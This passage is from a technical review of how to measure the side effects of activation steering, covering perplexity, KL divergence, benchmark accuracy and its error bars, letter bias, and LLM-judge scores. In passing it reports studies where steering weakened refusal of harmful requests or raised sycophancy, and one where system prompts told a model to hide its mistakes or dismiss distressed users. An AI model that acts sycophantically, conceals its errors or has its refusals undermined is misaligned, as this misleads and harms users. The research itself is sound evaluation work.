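Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, used this arrangement when trying to stop Gemma-2-9B-IT from reciting the openings of famous novels. In each of 100 runs, they chose a sparse-autoencoder feature at random, a layer from 9, 20 and 31, and a strength between −100 and 100. They multiplied each feature by its largest observed activation, so these strengths are on yet another scale. To test the model's language ability, they asked it to paraphrase 50 sentences from news articles. They used GPT-2, a much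 older and smaller model, to calculate perplexity, apparently on those paraphrases.

| Layer steered | Perplexity ratio | METEOR score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 33.61 |
| 9 | 2.166 | 13.94 |
| 20 | 1.798 | 17.63 |
| 31 | 1.791 | 21.93 |

METEOR measures how closely a paraphrase matches reference sentences, and higher is better. Steering at layer 9 did the most damage on both measures. Steering at layers 20 and 31 gave almost identical perplexity ratios, but the paraphrases from layer 31 were clearly closer to the references. Suri and colleagues call the average ratio of 1.9 a slight degradation, although it means perplexity nearly doubled. Each figure also combines weak and strong interventions, so none of them is an estimate of the loss at a particular strength.

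With generated text, a lower perplexity isn't necessarily good news. Let p be the unsteered model's distribution and q the steered model's. If the steered model samples freely from q and the unsteered model scores the result, the average loss is

entropy(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The entropy is the steered model's uncertainty about what it will write next. Suppose the unsteered model has an entropy of 2.0 per token, and steering lowers this to 1.2 while producing a KL divergence of 0.5 from the original distribution. The average loss is then 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, down from 2.0, so perplexity falls by 26% even though the model's behaviour has changed a lot.

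This happened in Pletenev's results. He steered two small models at fixed relative strengths and had them answer 200 instructions three times each, then scored the answers with the unsteered model. The table gives the perplexity ratios for a vector that makes text more formal and for a random vector.

| Relative strength | Formality, Llama-3.2-1B | Formality, Qwen3-1.7B | Random, Llama-3.2-1B | Random, Qwen3-1.7B |
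|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 1.46 |
| 0.4 | 1.23 | 0.72 | 1.98 | 5,834 |
| 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 13.8 | too degenerate to score |
| 0.8 | 11.9 | too degenerate to score | 86.9 | 3,549 |

In Qwen, formality steering made the text more predictable up to a relative strength of 0.4, which Pletenev attributes to blander, more generic phrasing. At 0.6, one answer in ten collapsed into a loop of repeated words, even though the perplexity ratio was only 1.15.

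Loops get low perplexity because language models are good at continuing patterns. If a five-token phrase is repeated 20 times, the scoring model might have a loss of 4 per token the first time and 0.05 per token after that. The average over all 100 tokens is then about 0.25, a perplexity of 1.3, which is far lower than that of ordinary prose. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) reports the same effect in text unrelated to steering, where perplexity fell when whole passages were repeated two, three or four times.

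Scoring the text with a different model doesn't solve the problem. Pletenev rescored the partly collapsed Qwen answers with Llama-3.1-8B, and the ratio changed from 1.15 to 1.13. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), a comparison of several intervention methods, perplexity under a stronger model also did not match the coherence of the text.

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared 48 combinations of model and method, including prompting and fine-tuning as well as steering. They used OLMo2-13B to calculate the perplexity of the generated text and a larger model to judge its fluency. The rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0. A string that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while the grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity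 of 50.31. Fluent text from fine-tuned models also tended to have high perplexity because it used richer vocabulary.

A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, correlated with fluency at 0.81. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would work as well for gentler methods that damage the text without making it repetitive. Pletenev used a similar check, rejecting any setting at which more than 5% of the answers were either empty or so repetitive that fewer than half of their four-word sequences were unique.

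He also replaced the perplexity ratio with the absolute value of its logarithm, so that falls count as changes as well as rises. This handles the bland text but not the loops. On Qwen, formality steering scores 0.33 on this measure at a relative strength of 0.4 but only 0.14 at 0.6, where the text was worse. The ratio rose from 0.72 to 1.15 between those strengths, so it must have passed through 1, where the measure would have been zero.

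### What KL divergence adds

The same two runs over fixed text that yield the perplexity ratio also yield a KL divergence at each position. Its average over N positions is

K = (1/N) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

The KL divergence K detects changes that perplexity misses when gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. Suppose a model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and steering changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. If the first token comes next 55% of the time in the text, the average loss hardly changes and the perplexity ratio is 1.000, but K is 0.020. K also tends to be less noisy, because it doesn't depend on which token happened to come next.

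But K doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. The wedding vector improved the predictions on wedding sentences, so its KL divergence there must have been positive. K also includes the target effect, since a model can't start talking about weddings without changing its probabilities. Experimenters therefore often measure K on neutral text, where the vector should ideally do nothing, and report the perplexity ratio alongside it.

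*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) includes a measure of side effects per unit of steering effect, which divides K by the size of the steering effect. This ratio can mislead when vectors have different strengths. For small interventions, K grows with the square of the strength while the steering effect grows roughly in proportion to it, so halving the strength roughly halves the ratio. A vector can therefore look efficient just because it was applied weakly.

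*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing all vectors at the same K. Since √K grows roughly in proportion to strength, the effect at the chosen K can be estimated by interpolating linearly in √K between two measured points. For example, if a vector has an effect of 0.2 at K = 0.01 (√K = 0.1) and 0.4 at K = 0.04 (√K = 0.2), its estimated effect at K = 0.0225 (√K = 0.15) is 0.3. The study measured K at the next token of neutral sentences, so two vectors that match there could still differ in K on the task's own prompts or over a long answer.

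## Accuracy on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks

A steered model may predict neutral text almost as well as before and still get more questions wrong, so most steering papers also report accuracy on a few standard benchmarks. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it depends on how the tester extracts an answer from the model's output. Many published comparisons use too few questions to detect a loss of a few percentage points.

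### Four common benchmarks

MMLU consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from the sciences to the humanities. The tester either compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, or has the model write an answer and looks for a letter in it. Comparing probabilities always yields a valid choice, so random guessing scores about 25%. With written answers, a reply without a recognisable letter counts as wrong, and the score can fall to zero. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten options, where random guessing scores about 10%.

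TriviaQA contains factual questions with no answer options. The tester compares the model's answer with a list of accepted ones, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Some testers require an exact match, and others accept a longer sentence that contains the right answer.

GSM8K's maths problems take several steps of written reasoning, and Vu and Nguyen checked the final number in two ways. The strict score requires the answer in a fixed format, while the flexible score uses the last number in the text. One of their steered models often gave the right number in the wrong format, so its strict score fell much further than its flexible score.

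IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or using no commas. The score is the share of instructions or prompts for which the output passes. A factually wrong essay can get full marks if it has the right length and punctuation.

### How many questions a comparison needs

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

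standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A test of Auto Steer, a commercial steering tool that lowered MMLU scores, used 171 questions. At 66% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34/171) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about 7 points either side. If the steered and unsteered models answered separate sets of 171 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 5.1 points, and a loss of less than about 10 points could be noise.

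When both models answer the same questions, most of this uncertainty cancels out. Only the questions that change between right and wrong matter. If D is the share that changes in either direction, and the overall difference is small, then

standard error of the difference ≈ √(D/n)

Suppose both models answer the same 1,500 questions and 6% of the answers change, 45 from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right. The observed difference is zero, with a standard error of √(0.06/1500) = 0.0063. The 95% interval is about ±1.2 points, compared with ±3.4 if each model answered a separate set of 1,500 questions at 66% accuracy. The narrower interval still doesn't exclude a one-point loss. Excluding one would take about 2,300 questions at the same rate of change, and excluding a half-point loss would take about 9,200. An experimenter with a capability budget, a limit on the loss they will accept,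 needs enough questions to detect a loss of that size.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these paired differences with their standard errors. When a model's answers vary from run to run, averaging several answers to each question also helps. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this can let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

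A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that steering was harmless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, which require evidence that any change is small. The experimenter decides in advance how large a change would still be negligible, and concludes that nothing important changed only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. These tests usually use a 90% interval. In the example above, that interval is ±1.04 points, so the steered model would narrowly fail with a limit of one point.

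All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage are not, and neither are repeated answers to one question. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites evidence that standard errors that account for this dependence can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. For the same reason, testing three vectors on the same 300 questions is not equivalent to testing one vector on 900 questions.

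### Small average changes and larger individual ones

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study of steering in a commercial model, examined whether adjusting internal features of Claude 3 Sonnet could reduce social biases. According to *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the adjustments reduced biases but worsened performance. Claude 3 Sonnet is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

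More recent studies often report that accuracy hardly changed. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, 2026) found that steering towards unrelated traits could make models more likely to give harmful answers. To check whether general damage to the models explained this, they tested six models on MMLU and TriviaQA with three contrastive vectors, each at strengths of −1.5 and 1.5. They describe performance as "virtually unchanged", with maximum changes typically below 5%. The table gives the unsteered accuracy and the largest change in either direction, in percentage points.

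| Model | MMLU, unsteered | Largest change | TriviaQA, unsteered | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66.6 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 8.5 | 47.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.1 | 12.3 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 78.2 | 3.2 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.7 | 1.5 | 64.2 | 0.0 |

Ten of the twelve changes are below 5 points, but five of those ten are exactly zero. Gemma scored 22.0% on MMLU in every condition, slightly worse than guessing. It may have output the same letter every time, or the scoring program may have parsed its answers incorrectly. Either way, the test can't detect a loss of knowledge, because the unsteered model already scores no better than chance.

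Accuracy moved in opposite directions in the two 7-billion-parameter models with larger shifts. Llama's fell in all six steered conditions, by 6 points on average. Qwen's rose in five of the six, by as much as 12.3 points. Steering is more likely to have corrected the form of some of Qwen's answers than to have taught it that much about law or chemistry. The unsteered model probably often gave answers in the wrong form, which made its score of 46.1% too low.

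A later paper by two of the same researchers, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), supports this explanation. It reports unsteered scores of 73.0% on MMLU and 57.2% on TriviaQA for the same Qwen model, compared with 46.1% and 18.0% in the earlier study. The paper introduces CAST, which removes from a steering vector the component that makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Li and Kasneci tested the original and corrected vectors for three traits, at strengths of −1 and 1, on all four benchmarks.

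The next table shows how the original vector for one trait, self-awareness, changed each score relative to the unsteered model. Each cell gives the change in percentage points at a strength of 1, then at −1.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −1.8 / −4.5 | +0.1 / −1.5 | −0.8 / +0.1 |
| GSM8K | −5.9 / −3.3 | −0.3 / −3.7 | −1.7 / −3.0 |
| IFEval | −1.2 / −0.4 | −0.7 / +0.6 | −1.6 / −0.9 |
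| TriviaQA | 0.0 / −2.6 | 0.0 / −5.7 | +1.1 / −9.5 |

Li and Kasneci write that the differences between CAST and the original vectors are mostly within a few percentage points. Losses relative to the unsteered model are larger. Across the three traits, the original vectors lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 3.3 to 6.8 points, and the largest loss with CAST was 7.2 points. If they used the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems and 15% of the answers changed, the 95% interval would be about ±2 points, so noise alone would not explain a loss of that size.

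CAST itself had a noticeable effect in a few cases. At a strength of −1, the original self-awareness vector raised the smaller Qwen model's IFEval score by 0.6 points, while the corrected vector lowered it by 4.6.

Accuracy also depended on the direction of steering. In the two Qwen models, the original vectors lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 2.5 to 9.5 points at a strength of −1, but changed it by no more than 1.4 points at a strength of 1. Testing only positive strengths would have missed almost all of the loss.

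In the larger Qwen model, steering at a strength of −1 lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 9.5 points but left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, although both benchmarks test factual knowledge. The margin argument is one possible explanation, since a multiple-choice answer changes only when another listed option becomes more likely, while a written answer can change when any other response does. Steering may also have made the model hedge or answer in longer sentences, so a strict scoring program could have rejected correct answers. Reading a sample of the answers newly marked wrong would help distinguish a loss of knowledge from a change of style.

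These results make the zero changes reported in the earlier study hard to accept. Li and colleagues built their self-awareness vector from the same kind of data and applied it at the same layer of the same 14-billion-parameter model, at a strength of 1.5 rather than 1. Yet their TriviaQA score was 62.8% in every condition. The steering may not have been active in those runs, in which case the scores don't measure its side effects.

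Three vectors are also a small sample. At a strength of −1, the three original vectors lowered the larger Qwen model's TriviaQA score by 7.4, 3.7 and 9.5 points, an average of 6.9. If they were a random sample of possible steering vectors, the 95% interval for the average effect would run from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 0.4. Adding more questions would not narrow it much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between vectors. (Li and Kasneci actually chose the three traits that were easiest to steer, so the results may not apply to others.)

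Vu and Nguyen tested only one behaviour, refusal. They rotated the activations to angles at 10-degree intervals around a full circle, using a variant of their method that changes an activation only if it already points towards refusal. At each angle they ran six short benchmarks, including versions of MMLU and GSM8K. Accuracy stayed close to the unsteered level in most models and was sometimes higher.

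However, each benchmark had only 100 questions. If 6% of the answers changed, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy would be nearly ±5 points, so a 3-point loss could easily be missed, and some of the gains are probably noise. The exception was Qwen 2.5 3B, whose accuracy dropped on all the benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees. This is much stronger evidence of a real loss than a single low score, because the drop appeared on different sets of questions and across a third of the circle. Vu and Nguyen suggest that the plane of rotation also contained other features, which may overlap more in small models.

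### Accuracy at higher strengths

Most of these experiments used moderate strengths, but Soo and colleagues measured accuracy at strengths up to 200 on Gemma-2-2B, the same small model whose perplexity began to rise more steeply at a strength of about 40. They used the first five MMLU questions from each subject (285 in total) and the first ten MMLU-Pro questions from each category, and averaged the results over three vectors, for anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories.

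All four methods of making a vector gave similar curves. Accuracy stayed near the unsteered level up to a strength of about 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. This pattern would be expected if most correct answers have a comfortable margin that only strong steering overcomes. The strength that worked best for steering towards love, 80, is in the range where accuracy fell sharply.

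A model that had only lost its knowledge would still get about a quarter of the MMLU questions right by guessing, so a score near zero suggests that the model no longer gave recognisable answers. This fits the incoherent text that Soo and colleagues saw at high strengths. The steep part of the curve may therefore reflect both wrong answers and unreadable ones. Reporting the share of invalid answers would separate the two.

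Soo and colleagues also noticed that three of the methods slightly raised MMLU-Pro accuracy at low strengths. They suggest that weak steering may act like a small amount of helpful noise. Their test contained only about 140 questions across MMLU-Pro's 14 categories, so a slight rise could come from two or three lucky answers.

People can disagree about how large a loss counts as small. Anthropic added persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as malice, during fine-tuning to stop a model from acquiring bad traits from its training data, and reported little to no loss on MMLU. One reader of the results disagreed, estimating that at a coefficient of 1 the malice score fell from about 90% to 50% while MMLU fell from about 58% to 50%. If that estimate is right, the eight-point loss is hard to call small. However, this method changes what the model learns during training,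 so these results don't measure the side effects of steering a finished model.

### When a vector favours a letter

Many steering vectors come from multiple-choice examples, so they can encode a bias toward a particular answer letter as well as the intended meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the two by keeping each vector fixed and changing which letter stood for which answer.

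Their main dataset was NormBank, which describes everyday situations where a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected depending on the details. They made one vector for each of three changes: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected. Each vector was the average difference in activations across up to 512 pairs of examples, recorded just before the answer and about three quarters of the way through the model. In these examples, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then added the vectors at a strength of 0.8 to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested the models on new situations.

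For the vector from taboo to expected, the letter effect is how much steering raises the log probability of C relative to A, whatever those letters now mean. The meaning effect is how much steering raises the log probability of the letter that now means expected relative to the one that now means taboo. Gao and colleagues subtracted the average effect of random vectors of the same length from both. The table gives the averages over all models and vectors.

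| Meaning of A, B and C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original labels, the letter effect and the meaning effect are identical by definition, so the usual test can't separate them. When the labels were changed so that A meant normal, B expected and C taboo, steering still shifted the log-odds toward the old letter by 3.07, multiplying its odds against the other letter by about 22. The meaning effect was −0.97, so steering reduced the odds of the intended answer to about 38% of their previous value.

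The average meaning effect over all six arrangements is about 1.0. A test with only the original labels would overstate it more than fourfold. These figures are changes in log-likelihood margins, so they don't show how many answers flipped.

Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. A vector that had shifted answers toward C tended to shift them toward Z or 3, though less strongly, and this effect was larger than that of the row in which an option appeared. In this larger test, Qwen's answers depended more on an option's meaning than on its letter, while the other three models' answers depended more on the letter.

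The letter preference seems to arise when the model reads the answer options. When Gao and colleagues built the vectors from activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the letter effect on probability shrank from 0.218 to 0.004. They also found that a component with 15.4% of the original vector's squared length carried 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing this component did not strengthen the meaning effect, so removing a letter preference is not enough to fix a poor vector.

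Results on two other datasets were mixed. In MNLI, the model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or neither. The letter effect was larger on average in all five new arrangements, but for Qwen the meaning effect was again larger. In Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates everyday actions as bad, OK or good, the meaning effect was larger in all five.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the model and the task. The layer may also matter. They steered at middle layers for Social Chemistry 101 but at later layers for the other two datasets. On NormBank, vectors applied halfway through the model also slightly favoured meaning over letter, and the letter preference dominated only at later layers.

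If a steering vector encodes a preference for one answer letter, it could also change scores on an unrelated benchmark. Suppose a model scores 66% on four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. If steering made it always choose C, its score would fall to 25% even if its knowledge were intact. A weaker preference would cause a smaller loss, which might be mistaken for mild damage to knowledge. Counting how often the model chooses each letter before and after steering would reveal the problem, and shuffling the labels when building the vector would help to prevent it.

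Multiple-choice scores can also misrepresent an intervention's effect on the behavior it targets. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on two Llama 2 chat models, and compared the multiple-choice scores with three LLM judges' ratings of the models' written answers. The refusal vector produced a large gain on the multiple-choice test but no detectable increase in written refusals. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice margin by 0.48 but made the written answers more sycophantic.

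## Judged quality and unintended behaviour in generated text

Scores from LLM judges can reflect changes that likelihood and exam accuracy miss, such as invented facts in a summary or a colder tone in a reply. The scores also include the judge's errors, and two studies may use "coherence" for different properties.

### How judges score text

The judge's prompt normally contains the user's request, the model's answer, a definition of the property and a description of each score. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add a worked example for each of four levels. They don't simply take the rating that the judge considers most likely. They read its probability for every rating r and compute the average:

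score = Σ r × p(r)

If the judge gives the ratings 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. If steering changes the answer and the probabilities become 0.1, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.15, the score falls to 2.65. The most likely rating is 3 in both cases, so a judge that returned only one rating would probably miss the change.

Scores for coherence, relevance and the intended behaviour are hard to separate. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), a test of the steering tool Auto Steer, the lowest coherence score covers answers that go off-task, so the coherence score partly measures relevance. The behaviour score also overlaps with coherence, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, broke each requested behaviour into weighted criteria and, for persuasiveness, assigned two of the five points to a clear, logical and coherent argument. Steering that makes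 text incoherent would therefore also lower the measured target effect.

### Checking the judge

A judge should not know which condition produced an answer. If the judge is a model, the experimenter can leave the condition out of the prompt, although the judge can still tell that badly degraded text came from the intervention. When the judge compares two answers, the experimenter should also randomise their order, since some judges favour the answer in a particular position.

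A second judge from another model family can show whether scores depend on the choice of judge. Ong and colleagues needed this check because their main judge, Gemma-4-31B, came from the same family as two of the three models they steered. They had Qwen-3.6-27B rescore some of the answers, and the rank correlation between the judges was 0.93 across 34,840 scores. But pooling many behaviours makes a high correlation easier to reach, because agreement about which behaviours are common and which are rare raises it. The judges could also agree because they make the same mistakes.

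The comparison with human ratings was less reassuring. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from drafts that a language model had written. Only four behaviours reached the team's pass mark, a rank correlation of 0.70: harmful-intent detection, empathy, simplicity for novices and the use of analogies. The lowest correlation was 0.30. With 20 answers, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.87, so some of the passes and failures could be due to chance.

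A stronger check would have several raters from outside the research team score answers from every steering strength. It would report how well the judge agrees with the raters on each behaviour separately. It would also report how well the raters agree with one another, because that is the most agreement one could realistically expect from the judge.

### Auto Steer on exam questions

Auto Steer, from the interpretability company Goodfire, turns a plain-language request such as "be humorous" into an intervention. It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and sets those features to new values. Sprejer and colleagues tested it with 14 requests. Ten were for innocuous behaviours, such as being funny, concise or diplomatic, and four were for behaviours relevant to safety, such as being persuasive or misleading.

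The evaluation used 171 questions, three from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to reason in writing before choosing an answer. It compared unsteered answers with answers produced by including the request in the prompt, by using Auto Steer, and by doing both. Behaviour and coherence were rated on five-point scales.

| Model and measure | Unsteered | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
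|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 17.8 points on the smaller model and 12.1 on the larger one, more than sampling error can explain. But the model had to put its choice in an answer tag, and Sprejer and colleagues counted a missing tag as an error, so these drops don't separate wrong answers from untagged ones. If 30% of the steered 8B answers had no tag, for example, accuracy on the rest would be 46.3/0.7 = 66%, the same as with prompting. The actual share of untagged answers could be much smaller.

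Sprejer and colleagues also found that answers with a coherence score near 1 were right 30 to 35% of the time, while those with a score of 5 were right 70 to 90% of the time. They take this as evidence that steering disrupts the reasoning itself. However, part of the relationship comes from the scoring rule, which counts answers with missing tags as wrong, because they report that missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent answers. Harder questions may also lead to both worse writing and more errors.

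Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the request. On the 8B model, it was still about 61% when the request was for concise, diplomatic or persuasive answers, but it fell to 33.3% for emotional answers, 32.2% for humorous ones and 24.7% for educational ones. The 70B model did better on most requests, but its accuracy fell to 36.3% when Auto Steer steered it towards motivational answers.

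Much of the target effect came from behaviours that exam questions rarely elicit. Unsteered answers scored about 4.9 for professionalism, which left almost no room to improve, but only 1.0 to 1.2 for being humorous, emotional, empathetic or motivational. Auto Steer typically raised those four scores to between 4 and 5. Gains of that size alone would raise the average over 14 behaviours by at least 0.8, but on the 8B model the average rose by only 0.56. So scores for some other behaviours probably fell, perhaps because their criteria penalised incoherent text.

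Prompting did no measurable harm, but it also had little effect on the target behaviour. On the 70B model, it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 points, so there is little reason to expect it to have reduced accuracy. A fair comparison would need prompts and steering settings with similar effects on the target behaviour. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and a weaker setting might have kept part of the behaviour change with less harm. They also had no human ratings to check the judge against.

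### Coherent answers with lower benchmark scores

Auto Steer damaged both coherence and accuracy. Other interventions can reduce accuracy while leaving coherence nearly intact, as Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts to hide its mistakes or be dismissive of distressed users, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. GPT-oss-120B scored each answer separately for the trait and for coherence, from 0 to 100.

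They compared three ways of applying each direction. Fixed steering adds the same vector at every token. The other two methods measure how far an activation lies along the direction and leave it unchanged if it is past a threshold. Otherwise, target steering moves it to a preset position, while mirror steering reflects it across the threshold, scaled by a chosen factor. If the threshold is 0, the preset position is 10 and the factor is 1, an activation at −0.1 moves to 10 under target steering but only to 0.1 under mirror steering.

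To measure lost ability, Herbster and colleagues tested the model under the same interventions on MMLU, where the unsteered model scored 82.2%, and on two benchmarks of written answers. MT-Bench contains 80 multi-turn conversations, and a judge scores the replies from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, a judge chooses between the steered and unsteered models' answers, so a win rate of 50%, after correcting for length, means no loss.

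| Method and trait | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU change, points | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, honesty | 24 → 75 | 89 | about −13 | lower | below 50% |
| Target, honesty | 24 → 77 | 87 | −16.4 | lower | below 50% |
| Mirror, honesty | 24 → 62 | 89 | −3.3 | little change | near 50% |
| Fixed, compassion | 25 → 78 | 87 | about −7 | lower | below 50% |
| Target, compassion | 25 → 75 | 91 | −3.9 | little change | near 50% |
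| Mirror, compassion | 25 → 71 | 95 | −0.1 | little change | near 50% |

Broadly the same methods did harm on all three benchmarks, but coherence scores differed little between methods. For honesty, target and mirror steering differed by 2 points in coherence and by 13 points on MMLU. One reason is that Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept coherence at 90% or more of its level under a well-behaved system prompt, so it could not fall far. The coherence judge also assessed an answer's language, not its factual accuracy. And the benchmark questions were ordinary ones, asked without the hostile system prompt, so steering had nothing to correct.

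That last difference may explain why target steering did so badly on honesty. On Llama, the activations for ordinary questions lay close to the honesty threshold or below it, so the method pushed many of them a long way for no benefit. On Qwen3.6-27B, target steering towards honesty changed MMLU accuracy by no more than about 0.6 points. Mirror steering did less harm on Llama but also recovered less honesty.

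A further test, with a vector against toxic language, gives exact win rates. Mirror steering won 49 to 53% of the AlpacaEval comparisons across the strengths tested, and target steering won 44 to 51%. Fixed steering won 37% at a strength of 1, 6% at 3 and 1% at 4. Yet at a strength of 3, the judge had given its answers to provocative prompts a coherence score of 90.5, compared with 93.5 for the well-behaved baseline. (The two tests used nearby layers, 26 and 29, so this is not quite the same intervention.)

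A win rate of 6% means that the judge nearly always preferred the unsteered answer, but the steered answers may be only slightly worse. If steering added one pointless sentence of sympathy to every answer, a careful judge might prefer the unsteered version every time, while MMLU scores would hardly change. Win rates are therefore sensitive to small, consistent flaws but are a poor measure of how serious those flaws are.

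Some losses in quality appeared only in longer conversations, so tests of a single reply would not detect them. Over ten turns of fixed steering towards compassion, coherence declined and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%. Repetition did not increase in this way under mirror steering.

Herbster and colleagues checked their judge by having it choose between pairs of answers in random order. This ranked the steering strengths in nearly the same order as the 0-to-100 scores did. The check guards against quirks of the scale but not against the judge's own preferences, because the same model produced both rankings. They also used sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as vectors, to measure how similar the steered answers were to those of the well-behaved model. Similarity peaked at about the same layers as the judged trait scores. This supports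 the choice of layer but is weaker evidence about the quality of the writing.

### Faithfulness and repetition in summaries

Summaries are easier to check than advice or conversation because the judge can compare each one with its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families as the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. Each intervention targeted a topic, a positive or negative tone, toxicity, or simple language.

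The evaluation measured the writing itself with perplexity and Distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences. To measure content, it compared each summary with one that a person had written. ROUGE counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore compares meaning using a language model's internal representations. These comparisons can penalise the target effect, because a deliberately optimistic summary will differ from a neutral reference even if everything in it is true.

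To validate the automatic measures, Braun and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate 250 summaries from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the source and for fluency. These ratings appear to come from steering for readability, because judged simplicity changed strongly with steering strength.

| Strength | Faithfulness | BERTScore | Fluency | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
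| 0 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The automatic measures follow the judged ones closely across the full range of strengths, but less closely at the moderate strengths people would use. At a strength of 1, BERTScore had fallen by 0.06 and faithfulness by only 0.01, as one would expect if simpler wording made the summary less similar to its reference but no less accurate.

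Braun and colleagues describe how, as the strength increases, the model first invents facts that suit the target, such as a happy event that the article never mentions, and at still higher strengths repeats words associated with the target. In the table, however, fluency falls faster than faithfulness. The difference probably comes from the choice of target, since Braun and colleagues found far more invention when steering for tone than for readability. Perplexity and Distinct-2 would not detect a fluent sentence about an invented event.

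Prompting had almost no effect on quality, but it gave weaker control in small models. Combining it with steering reduced the steering strength required. Shifting Gemma 12B's tone by half a point on a scale from −1 to 1 took a strength of about 1.5, but only 0.5 when the prompt specified the same tone. At high strengths, the combination also degraded the summaries.

Most vectors did not change the other measured properties until the text began to break down. The exception was the toxicity vector, which also made summaries more negative. Steering towards a negative tone did not make them noticeably more toxic. The study measured only four properties, so it could not have found many side effects.

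### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues looked for side effects on a much larger scale. They listed 67 behaviours, from empathy and humour to minimal code changes and caution about numbers, and measured how steering towards each one affected all the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some steering vectors did not reliably change the behaviour they targeted, which left 52, 52 and 47 working vectors respectively.

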